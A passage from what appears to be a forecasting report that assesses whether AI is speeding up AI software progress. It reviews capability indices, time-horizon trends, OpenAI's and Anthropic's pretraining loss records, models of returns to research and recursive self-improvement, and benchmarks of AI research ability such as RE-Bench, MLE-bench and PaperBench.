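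This makes speed harder to infer from efficiency. The definition of speed holds computing power fixed, but the rates in the table come from a period when the compute used in notable training runs grew about fourfold a year. A laboratory that suddenly trains a much larger model may therefore record a jump in algorithmic efficiency even though neither people nor AI have discovered anything new. This dependence on scale also matters for the ceiling.

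### Capability indices and time horizons

Instead of measuring efficiency, a forecaster can measure what the finished models can do, for instance with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI builds related indices with a statistical model from educational testing. This method gives each AI model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and assumes that the chance of a correct answer rises along an S-shaped curve as θ − b grows. It can place a new model on the same scale as an older one even if the two were never given the same tests. The ECI puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

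Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, cites Epoch AI's estimate that the best ECI score rises by 16.6 points a year. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a forum essay, compares these points to IQ points, whose spacing, unlike that of metres, comes from modelling assumptions. A steeper line on an ECI graph therefore shows faster progress on that scale, but ability itself may not be growing at a proportionally higher rate.

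METR's time horizon has a more natural unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, gives a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon has been growing faster. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The AXRP interview describes a later METR update in which the horizon doubles about every 3.5 months, or grows about tenfold a year.

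These growth rates are more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times are off by as much as people typically differ from one another. METR may also have used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could affect the trend and has not yet been tested.

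To infer speed from this trend, a forecaster needs to know how much of the trend comes from software. Parker Whitfill and colleagues estimate that software explains 46% of the growth in time horizons. If that share still holds and AI doubles the pace of software progress while everything else continues as before, the horizon would grow 1.46 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. Its doubling time would fall from 3.5 months to 2.4. At a speed of 1.3, the low end of the range for Anthropic in early 2026, the doubling time would fall only to 3.1 months. A change that small is very hard to detect with a handful of leading models a year, so steady trends in capability are weak evidence that AI isn't speeding up software progress.

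### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested for a change of pace on four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. It compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date. Because a flexible curve can match almost any past data, the study fitted each curve to the early models only and scored it on how well it predicted later ones, mainly over the next six months. It then added the next data point, repeated the fitting and scoring, and checked whether dropping individual points would change which curve predicted best.

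Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Fitting one straight line to reasoning models and another to the rest gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several steadily accelerating curves predicted individual measures nearly as well, so the test cannot determine the growth rate. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, perhaps because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, or because there was only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

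AI help is an unlikely cause of this acceleration, because the break came in 2024, when coding agents were still poor. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* pointed out in late 2026 that the break came from OpenAI's models, whose ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast once the company introduced reasoning models. The trend for Anthropic's models also became about twice as steep, but not until late 2025. If coding agents had caused this second break, as many people think, and so added a new speed-up to the old one, the frontier would now be moving about four times as fast as before 2024, but it isn't. Each company sped up once, and Anthropic may just have scaled up reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI.

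That explanation would make both breaks temporary. *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, an earlier forum post, argues that laboratories first used little compute for reinforcement learning and then rapidly raised it towards the amount they use for pretraining. Progress is unusually fast while they catch up, then returns to its earlier rate, less than a year ahead of where the older trend would have put it.

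METR had more evidence about Anthropic than outsiders do. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and researchers at both organisations were still very uncertain how to interpret it. One published chart plots Anthropic's models on AECI, the company's own version of the index. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew it with only the public models, with only the Opus family, and with no trend lines. The data fitted a jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. METR rejects the idea that there was only a jump, but how much Anthropic has accelerated still depends partly on how much of the rise comes from introducing a bigger model.

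### OpenAI's loss record

The most striking trend break so far is in pretraining loss. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of its own code, which the models did not train on. Pachocki hopes laboratories will use these losses as a shared measure for pacing AI development.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2, almost three years later, was hardly better than GPT-4. Loss started falling again with GPT-5.3 and has since dropped below 0.8. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

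Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the record and let the data determine where they meet. Excluding an unreleased internal model that OpenAI also plotted, loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. METR now gives a range of four to ten for this ratio, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

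Some of the pattern could come from the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and a tokeniser that cuts text into longer fragments makes each fragment harder to predict. If the published figures don't correct for this, they understate progress around 2024 and make the flat stretch look flatter than it was. This wouldn't explain a fall in 2026 unless the tokeniser changed again. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that the test sample is small. Critics also object that recent models train more heavily on code, which would help them on a test made of code. Ivanov found that this mattered little for open-weight models, whose results were similar on code, web text and other data.

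A larger problem is that equal falls in loss do not represent equal amounts of progress. If L − E shrinks as a power of effective compute, each equal reduction in loss takes more effective compute as the loss approaches E. Nobody outside OpenAI can estimate E for its private code, so any conversion from loss to effective compute is a guess. With the compute exponent of 0.154 from the Chinchilla work, a fall from 0.90 to 0.76 would take about 6 times the effective compute if E is 0.3, 16 times if E is 0.5 and 59 times if E is 0.6.

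The growth rates that Davidson and colleagues used in 2025 imply that effective compute normally grows about thirteenfold a year. If E is around 0.5, the fall in loss in 2026 corresponds to little more than one year of normal growth. In that case, the previous three years are unusual, because a thousandfold increase in effective compute should have lowered the loss much further than it did.

### Delayed research or AI help

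gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, explains the record in just this way. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account OpenAI fixed its problems with large training runs, applied two years of ordinary human research in one go, and then made several quick increases in scale with computing power it already had. gw regards this as the null hypothesis, the explanation that any claim about AI has to beat.

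The dates favour gw's account for the start of the break. By outside estimates, the largest training runs last three to four months, so OpenAI must have settled most of Spud's design by the end of 2025. AI gave researchers only modest help at that time. Even if METR's late-2025 trial underestimated that help, it is hard to see how it could explain a sevenfold change.

The later models are harder to explain. Loss kept falling steeply in the five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's researchers had much stronger agents by then and were using far more of them, so AI could have contributed to this drop, but larger training runs could equally account for it. OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the training compute for each model, which would let outsiders see how much of the improvement remained after allowing for scale. Pachocki expects that an avalanche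 of advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could arrive as soon as 2027, which suggests that most of AI's contribution was still to come.

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December. It runs from the first Claude model in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI test on different data, so only the slopes of their curves are comparable. METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is much less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was almost flat.

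This counts against AI as the main cause of OpenAI's break. Anthropic's engineers were relying heavily on Claude over the same months, so if AI help could suddenly multiply the pace of pretraining by seven, Anthropic's curve should show it too. Delayed research would produce a sharp break at OpenAI, which had stalled, and only a mild one at Anthropic, which had not. Anthropic's mild acceleration still needs an explanation, and scale is a weaker candidate here. The Chinese report quotes Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, as writing that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations of training compute, often far less. That points to better algorithms and data, though it doesn't show whether people or AI found them.

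### Why capability indices show no such break

Neither ECI nor the METR Capability Index (MCI) has a break in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR uses MCI alongside time horizons in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). One might expect a sevenfold change in the pace of pretraining to make both indices rise faster, unless something else slowed down or the loss leaves out much of what makes a model capable.

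It leaves out a great deal. Kaplan's article compares the losses of several OpenAI models with their scores on the capability index, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, reproduces the figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, meaning they predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher, which is more than a year's progress at the frontier. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The loss doesn't measure that gain because it depends only on pretraining. OpenAI says that letting the model reason first doesn't lower the loss either. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also had nearly the same loss, but they scored 130,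 133 and 140.

GPT-4.5 is the opposite case, since its loss is much lower than o3's but it scores 12 ECI points less. It scored 10 points more than GPT-4o, with a loss 0.028 lower. If every fall in loss were worth that much, the rate at which loss has fallen since February 2026 would add about 56 points a year, more than three times the actual trend. Evidently, the same fall in loss does not always bring the same gain in ability.

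In a research note of 5 December, summarised by Techkoll, METR offered a hypothesis that could explain this. Models differ in how much their answers improve when they can write more before finishing. Progress on this raises benchmark scores even when the loss stays the same. OpenAI's models may have improved mostly in this way while the loss was flat, and mostly through pretraining since then, so that total ability rose at a fairly steady rate. If the hypothesis is right, the break in the loss marks a change in where progress comes from more than a change in its overall speed.

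Ivanov has estimated how much of the progress in open-weight models, whose losses anyone can measure, came from pretraining and how much came from elsewhere. Across 19 reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year among models with the same loss. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so about 52% of the progress came from outside pretraining (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%), and a forecaster who tracked only loss would have missed it. The leading laboratories may divide their efforts differently.

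### Checklist for attributing a trend break to AI

1. Check the measurement first. A new tokeniser, a small test sample or a different choice of models can bend a trend line. Agreement between two indices helps less than it seems to if both depend on similar benchmarks, since the same artefact could affect both.

2. Date the break by when the laboratory settled the model's design, not by when the model came out. AI can't have caused improvements that researchers had finished before they had capable AI tools.

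3. Find out whether compute changed, including the compute for reinforcement learning. Better algorithms can also look more efficient simply because the training run was larger.

4. Look at the years before the break. A long flat stretch suggests a backlog, and the fair comparison is then with the trend from before the stall.

5. Compare laboratories. If several with similar access to AI speed up at about the same time, AI help becomes more plausible. If they speed up a year apart, each as it adopts the same technique, the technique is the better explanation.

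6. Compare loss with an index of finished models. A break in only one of them may mean that progress has moved from one stage of training to another.

7. Compare the size of the break with the uplift inside the laboratory. A speed between 1.3 and 2.1 cannot account for a sevenfold change, although it could be part of the cause.

8. Write down what each explanation predicts for the next few models. A backlog runs out, and so does a one-time increase in reinforcement learning, after which progress should slow. If AI is responsible, the faster pace should last once the backlog is gone, and it should be clearest in models designed after the laboratory got its best research agents.

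## Judging whether a speed-up would sustain itself

To judge whether a speed-up would keep growing, a forecaster has to compare two effects. Better AI does more research, which speeds up progress, but the easiest improvements are found first, which slows it down. Most attempts to compare the two start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995.

### Jones's law with AI as the researcher

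For AI software, Jones's law is

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is the rate at which it improves, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive that labour is. The exponents λ and β stand for two kinds of diminishing returns.

The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, a laboratory needs four times as many researchers to double its rate of progress. The exponent β accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate, δ L^λ A^(−β). If β is 1 and algorithms become twice as efficient, the same researchers achieve only half the percentage growth. For any positive β, growth slows as algorithms improve if the number of researchers stays fixed.

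That can change once AI does the research. Ord sets L equal to C × A, where C is the computing power that runs the AI researchers, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many of them on the same chips. With C fixed, Jones's law becomes

growth rate of A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and the acceleration sustains itself. If λ is smaller, growth slows even though the number of AI researchers keeps growing. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r, so the threshold is r = 1. When research effort grows steadily, r is also the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort.

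Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives an example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and progress is speeding up. If it takes six papers, they need three months, and progress is slowing down.

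Ord uses r for a different quantity, the whole exponent 1 + λ − β. Both versions of r equal 1 when λ equals β, but they usually differ otherwise. With λ = 1, for example, an r of 3 in this report corresponds to an r of about 1.67 in Ord's.

The further r is from 1, the faster the doublings speed up or slow down. With λ = 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, which is 0.89 times at r = 1.2 and 1.19 times at r = 0.8. If the first doubling takes a month, ten doublings (a thousandfold gain) take about 6 months at r = 1.2, 10 months at r = 1 and 25 months at r = 0.8.

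Progress can be fast for a while even if it doesn't sustain itself. In Forethought's example with r = 0.7 and a first doubling that takes one month, software improves about thirtyfold in under a year before progress slows substantially. Self-sustaining progress can also accelerate gradually. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that after full automation, software would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled, though the number could be as low as two or higher than ten. If λ is 1, five doublings correspond to an r of 1.25.

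### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research, because r also describes how much efficiency has improved in response to human effort. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate while research effort also grew, the extra effort must have been just enough to offset the rising difficulty. In that case, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

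Several of the estimates below come from Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, as Forethought reports them. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill review estimates for language models, vision and reinforcement learning. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates returns separately for efficiency and for the range of tasks AI can do, and argues that both returns have to exceed 1.

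| Source | Data | r |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Training efficiency in image recognition, against the number of researchers | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Training data needed in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming, a standard optimisation problem | 1.1 |
| Forethought | Algorithms of all kinds, improving 28% a year while the programming workforce grew about 7% | About 4 |
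| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, vision and reinforcement learning | A substantial chance of exceeding 1, with ranges that also include lower values |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Language models, with efficiency and research effort both tripling each year | 1 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of recent AI models | 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52) |
| Forethought | Overall judgement for AI software | 1 to 4, or 0.5 to 2 with a fixed stock of chips |

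Forethought's overall range is higher than the vision estimate mainly because of two adjustments. One allows for gains from fine-tuning, better tools around the model and faster inference, and the other for new abilities that efficiency figures miss. Each could raise r by up to a factor of two, but both are guesses. Forethought then halves the range for a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, because past researchers had more computing power for experiments every year and could look for easy improvements at each new scale of training. This halving is large enough to move much of the range below the threshold, and it is hard to dismiss because Gundlach and colleagues found that most algorithmic gains depend on scale.

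Both parts of the ratio are also hard to measure. Estimates of yearly efficiency gains for language models range from 1.9-fold to tenfold. If research effort triples each year, the lowest estimate gives an r of 0.6 and the highest gives 2.1. Measuring research effort by counting papers in a field leaves out ideas from other fields, and counting a laboratory's own staff and chips leaves out the outside research the laboratory builds on.

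Even a perfect estimate of r from historical data might not apply to the loop. The vision data measure how efficiently people can train a model, whereas the number of AI researchers a chip can run depends on how efficiently the trained model runs. r must also fall eventually, because it reaches zero when no improvement is left to find. An r above 1 in the past therefore shows only that acceleration could have sustained itself at that time. Forethought points out that the sooner AI automates the research, the less r will have fallen by then.

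The estimates of r most relevant to language models are close to 1, with wide ranges on both sides, so historical data on r justify little more than even odds either way. Ho and Whitfill conclude that the best way to make progress now is to run experiments.

### A calibration for AI that does part of the work

The condition r > 1 assumes that AI supplies all the research labour. Cunningham and colleagues derive a more general condition that also applies while people still do much of the work:

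r × (gain in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per gain in efficiency) > 1

The gains in research effort and efficiency are differences in natural logarithms, which are close to percentage changes when small. Under full automation with L = C × A, research effort rises in proportion to efficiency, so the last two factors multiply to 1 and the condition is again r > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues set r to 1, as in the table. They take the last factor from the relationship between training compute and ECI across models, which gives 6.5 points for each unit of natural logarithm, or about 15 points for a tenfold gain in efficiency. The middle factor must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or 0.15, which means acceleration sustains itself if one more ECI point makes research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the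 condition if switching to the newer model had raised its research productivity by 15%.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. The fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in 2026, spread over 16 points, comes to about 9% a point (the natural logarithm of 4, divided by 16). Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold uplift over the same 16 points. They conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration.

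The 9% is probably too high as an average. Anthropic considers the fourfold figure an overestimate. The figure also describes what researchers produce, whereas research effort depends on chips for experiments as well. Under forecasters' conversion rules, a fourfold uplift corresponds to a speed of only 1.3 to 2.1. If speed is a fair stand-in for total research effort, the return falls to between 2% and 5% per point. The survey was also about Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, so the uplift and the 16 points come from different models.

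The 15% threshold could be wrong too. If algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year, the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, r would be 2.1 and the threshold would drop to about 7%. The fourfold uplift would then be enough, but the figures corrected for chips would still be too low. A threefold yearly gain fits the trend in ECI better. With training compute growing 4.2-fold a year, it would raise ECI by 16.5 points a year, almost exactly the 16.6 that Epoch AI observes, while a tenfold gain would raise it by about 24. This check depends on the 6.5-point conversion, which treats better algorithms as equivalent to more chips. If the best algorithms help only in larger training runs, a laboratory with fixed chips would gain fewer points from them and the threshold would be higher.

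The assumption most likely to change the answer is that every point is worth the same. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to be rising, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Suppose the return started at zero in February 2025 and rose steadily over the 16 points. With a fourfold uplift, it would average 9% but reach 17% by the last point, which is over the threshold. With Kwa's central uplift of 2.5, it would reach only about 11%, and less after a correction for chips. The latest models might therefore meet the condition even though the average does not, but only if the uplift were about as large as Anthropic's staff believed.

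Comparing two successive models directly would be much more informative than averaging over more than a year. In METR's fixed-task pilot, which illustrates how this could work, Claude Fable 5 gave a 1.8-fold speed-up over Claude Opus 4.6. That speed-up would meet the 15% threshold if the two models were less than about 4 ECI points apart. But it comes from a single task, and the calculation again ignores any time spent waiting for experimental compute.

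The calibration covers only the gain from smarter AI. Better inference algorithms also let the same chips do more AI work, which creates a second feedback loop. In principle, the two loops together could sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. Cunningham and colleagues think the inference loop is currently weak, citing a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human labour kept producing improvements for longer. The result also counts against the assumption that L grows in proportion to A, because a hundred times as many agents may mostly find the same improvements.

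### Why runaway growth needs ever shorter generations

Jones's law assumes that progress is continuous, with each improvement helping research as soon as AI finds it. Under this assumption, the law predicts infinite efficiency at a finite date if r is above 1. If r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes one month, that date is about nine months away. A laboratory that takes three months to train each model can complete only three generations in that time.

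Ord replaces the continuous equation with separate turns of the loop. Each turn has a generation time and adds some improvement. Growth reaches infinity by a finite date if and only if

- the generation times of all the turns add up to a finite total, and
- the improvements from all the turns add up to infinity.

Each turn adds a finite amount, so reaching infinity takes infinitely many turns. These fit into a finite period only if the time each turn takes shrinks towards zero fast enough.

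Ord illustrates this with an older model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers, and then run on the faster computers. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so the whole infinite series of doublings takes four years. If the generation times were instead 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total would grow without limit, and there would be no date by which all the doublings were complete. Bigger improvements per generation would not change this. Efficiency also stays finite on every date if generation time has any minimum, even one day, no matter how much each generation adds.

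The theorem allows self-sustaining acceleration. Even with a fixed generation time, growth can speed up as long as each generation multiplies efficiency by more than the last one did. This growth is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity, and Ord argues that we should expect it by default from an explosive loop.

Ord also describes how acceleration could end even if efficiency has no ceiling. AI shortens the generation time until it reaches some practical minimum, while each generation improves efficiency by the same proportion. Suppose each generation doubles efficiency. Going from one generation a year to one a month would raise annual growth from twofold to about 4,000-fold, where it would stay. While generations were getting shorter, the data would look like self-sustaining acceleration. A forecaster who tracked only efficiency would not know that the growth rate was about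 to level off, so Ord suggests requiring laboratories to report their generation times for both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

Ord adds that even a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerous.

### How much retraining would slow the loop

Training mostly determines whether generation time can keep falling. In March 2025, before Ord's paper, Forethought argued that retraining would delay a software explosion but not prevent it. A laboratory can use part of each efficiency gain to finish training sooner instead of building a stronger model. For example, if training becomes 30 times as efficient, the next run could take a third of the time and still use ten times the effective compute.

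The note on retraining estimates how much retraining would slow acceleration. In its central estimate, software has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles, ignoring retraining. Keeping up that pace also means halving the length of training runs, which uses up one more doubling, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In a much more explosive scenario, where one doubling of software would be enough to double the pace, retraining raises the number to two, so acceleration takes twice as long.

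The delay is longer if automation arrives suddenly, before laboratories have shortened their training runs. Forethought also modelled a laboratory whose first fully automated AI researcher took 100 days to train. In one version, every improvement takes effect immediately and efficiency goes to infinity in about 5 months. In the other, the laboratory uses half its compute for continual retraining, and the process takes about 16 months, or about 10 months if the first training run took 30 days. An explosion within 10 months is unlikely in this model unless training runs are already short when AI takes over the research or large gains come from changes that need no retraining.

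Both arguments assume that a laboratory can halve training time whenever it halves the computation. Ord doubts that this can continue indefinitely and expects training time to reach a minimum. Some turns of the loop are already very short. For example, an agent can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but this improves only a small part of the system, and the gains would probably run out quickly if the model itself stayed the same.

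The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Forethought does not expect infinite growth either. A forecast depends on how far training time can fall before something else limits the pace. Cutting a 90-day run to one day would use up about two orders of magnitude of training efficiency, which is feasible only if the ceiling is high. The laboratory would also have to shorten its experiments and safety tests by a similar factor, or these would limit the pace instead.

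### Why fast progress is not enough evidence

Since generation times cannot reach zero, a forecaster needs a test that allows for delay. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, borrows one from the study of epidemics, where the reproduction number is how many new infections each case causes. The equivalent for AI is

R = χa/σ

Here, a is how much a small improvement in AI's research ability could raise later research productivity, χ is the share of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is the rate at which further progress becomes harder. The effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1.

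Suppose an improvement could raise research productivity by 20%, and half of that gain reaches the next model. The improvement also uses up enough easy ideas to make research 8% less productive. R is then 0.10/0.08, or 1.25. If human reviewers became overloaded and only a third of the gain reached the next model, R would fall to about 0.83, even though the AI was just as capable.

Burtsev's number agrees with the condition from Jones's law. If AI does all the research and capability means the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, then χa is λ and σ is β, so R equals r. Burtsev's more general form is useful because it separates what the AI could contribute from what a laboratory manages to use.

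R does not depend on the ordinary pace of research. More chips or more people help a laboratory make gains faster but also use up the easy ideas faster, so in Burtsev's basic model they speed up progress without changing whether it amplifies itself. A laboratory can therefore improve its models very quickly with R well below 1, for example by spending far more each year. The steep fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 would fit this description if delayed research and larger training runs caused it.

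Self-amplification can also begin without visibly fast progress. When R is only slightly above 1, each cycle adds little, and a graph of benchmark scores would look much the same as before. The length of a cycle also limits growth, because the effect of an improvement can grow by at most a factor of R per cycle, however much research a laboratory does. If R is 1.25, the effect can grow by at most 25% a year when a cycle takes a year, and by at most a factor of about 2.4 a year when it takes three months.

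A forecaster therefore has to estimate the gain from AI and the rising difficulty of research separately, over several generations of models. R can also fall back below 1 as remaining improvements become harder to find. Burtsev's paper identifies the quantities to measure but does not estimate them for any real laboratory, and its simulations are illustrations, not forecasts.

Measuring one laboratory may not be enough, because improvements spread through publications, shared tools and people who change jobs. Suppose two similar laboratories each have an R of 0.7 from their own work and gain another 0.4 from the other's. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have an R of 1.1.

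## Measuring how widely the gains apply

The feedback loop stays strong only if AI can improve most of what goes into a model. If AI improves only some parts, the others soon limit progress, which looks explosive for a while and then almost stops. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. For example, when two necessary steps each use half the compute, a tenfold efficiency gain in one makes training 1.8 times as efficient, but a second tenfold gain in the same step raises the total to just under 2 times.

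Even if AI could do every AI research task, the better algorithms it produced might help mainly with mathematics and code. A forecaster therefore has to measure generality both across the tasks of AI research and across tasks outside it.

### Three benchmarks of research ability

In 2024, Wijk and colleagues at METR published RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine learning engineering tasks. On most of them, the agent can run a scoring function to get an exact score for its current solution. Human experts did the same tasks, so researchers can compare people and agents given equal time. Early agents scored higher than the experts when both had little time, but lower when both had more.

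*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tests AI agents on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a dataset. An agent gets the description and data, has up to 24 hours on a machine with one graphics chip (GPU), and submits a file of predictions. A program scores the predictions and works out where they would have placed on the competition's leaderboard. The main result is the share of attempts that would have won a medal. A bronze medal requires a place in the top 10% if at least 1,000 teams entered, but only the top 40% if fewer than 250 did.

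The leaderboards are a demanding human baseline. Only nine people have ever won medals in 75 Kaggle competitions. But the comparison isn't quite fair to either side, because the contestants often had weeks or months and the agents have newer tools.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent can replicate 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference. The agent has to write all the code from scratch, without looking at the original authors' code, and the evaluators then run it on a fresh machine. The evaluators worked with one author of each paper to break the work into a tree of small requirements, 8,316 across all the papers. A language model marks each requirement as passed or failed, and the score is a weighted average.

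Eight people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning provided the human baseline. On three of the papers, the best of three human attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1. The model led at first, but its score hardly rose after the first hour, and people overtook it after about a day. It was also much better at writing code than at getting results. On the full set of papers, o1 scored 43% when graded only on its code, and 24% when the code also had to run and reproduce the findings.

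### Where the scores stand now

Agents have largely solved MLE-bench. In the original study, the best agent used OpenAI's o1-preview and won medals in 16.9% of its attempts. *The FM Agent* (2025) reports 43.6%. On Steel.dev's *Coding agent benchmark*, a public leaderboard, the top agent combines four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and reaches 77.8% overall and 90.9% on the 22 easiest competitions. *EurekAgent* (2026) reports 85.7%, but this is based on six medals in seven selected competitions, with one attempt at each. The guidelines for OpenAI's *MLE-bench* recommend at least three attempts per competition.

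Part of the rise could come from memorisation, because the competitions and many winning solutions are public. Chan and colleagues tested GPT-4o with descriptions rewritten to make the competitions harder to recognise, and its medal rate stayed the same. They could not rule out memorisation in later models.

Cunningham and colleagues summarise the newest results on tasks like those in RE-Bench, taken from the 2026 system cards for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. On optimisation problems, the models generally beat people who had between 8 and 40 hours, but they rarely solved complex debugging problems.

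PaperBench remains in use in a shorter form. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2-Codex on ten of the papers and on 30 of the Kaggle competitions.

Once agents solve most of a benchmark, researchers can still learn from it by timing people who do its tasks with and without AI. In CORE-Bench, which is similar to PaperBench but easier, the agent gets the original authors' code and has to reproduce their results. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir et al., 2026) found that AI help made people about twice as fast at this kind of work. The true speedup is probably larger, because a fifth of the attempts without AI ran out of time.

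### What the benchmarks leave out

All three benchmarks start after someone has decided what to work on. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that Kaggle competitions come with a clear problem, clean data and a clear measure of success, while researchers often have to work these out themselves. In PaperBench, the original authors had already found a question with a publishable answer.

Evidence on choosing what to do is thinner. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its researchers, within projects that people had already started. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models of 2025. R&D World describes a less encouraging experiment, in which agents wrote whole research papers and showed poor judgement. The team repeated one run with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and saw almost all the same failures. When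 they asked Claude Fable 5 to repair the agents' software, it gave heavy weight to a single sample, one of the faults it was meant to fix. But the study was small, and its design may have encouraged bad papers, because the agents had to produce one even if they had found nothing worth reporting.

The benchmarks also leave out large training runs. Agents in MLE-bench and PaperBench work with one modest GPU, and GPT-4o won about as many MLE-bench medals with no GPU as with two. A laboratory has to decide which changes to include in a run that uses many thousands of chips. Since many algorithmic gains appear only at scale, skill with small models may not carry over to that decision.

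Benchmarks rarely include work that is hard to check, because preparing and marking it takes so long. For PaperBench, agreeing on the requirements for each paper took several weeks, and marking one attempt by hand took experts tens of hours. The automatic judge costs about $66 a paper and its marks agree fairly well with those of human markers, but it works only because people had already divided the work into thousands of small questions.

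Several benchmarks from autumn 2026 are meant to resemble real research more closely. *ARE-bench* (2026) places agents in researchers' actual sessions and workspaces, *Into the Unknown* (2026) uses open scientific problems, and *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) extends paper reproduction to other disciplines.

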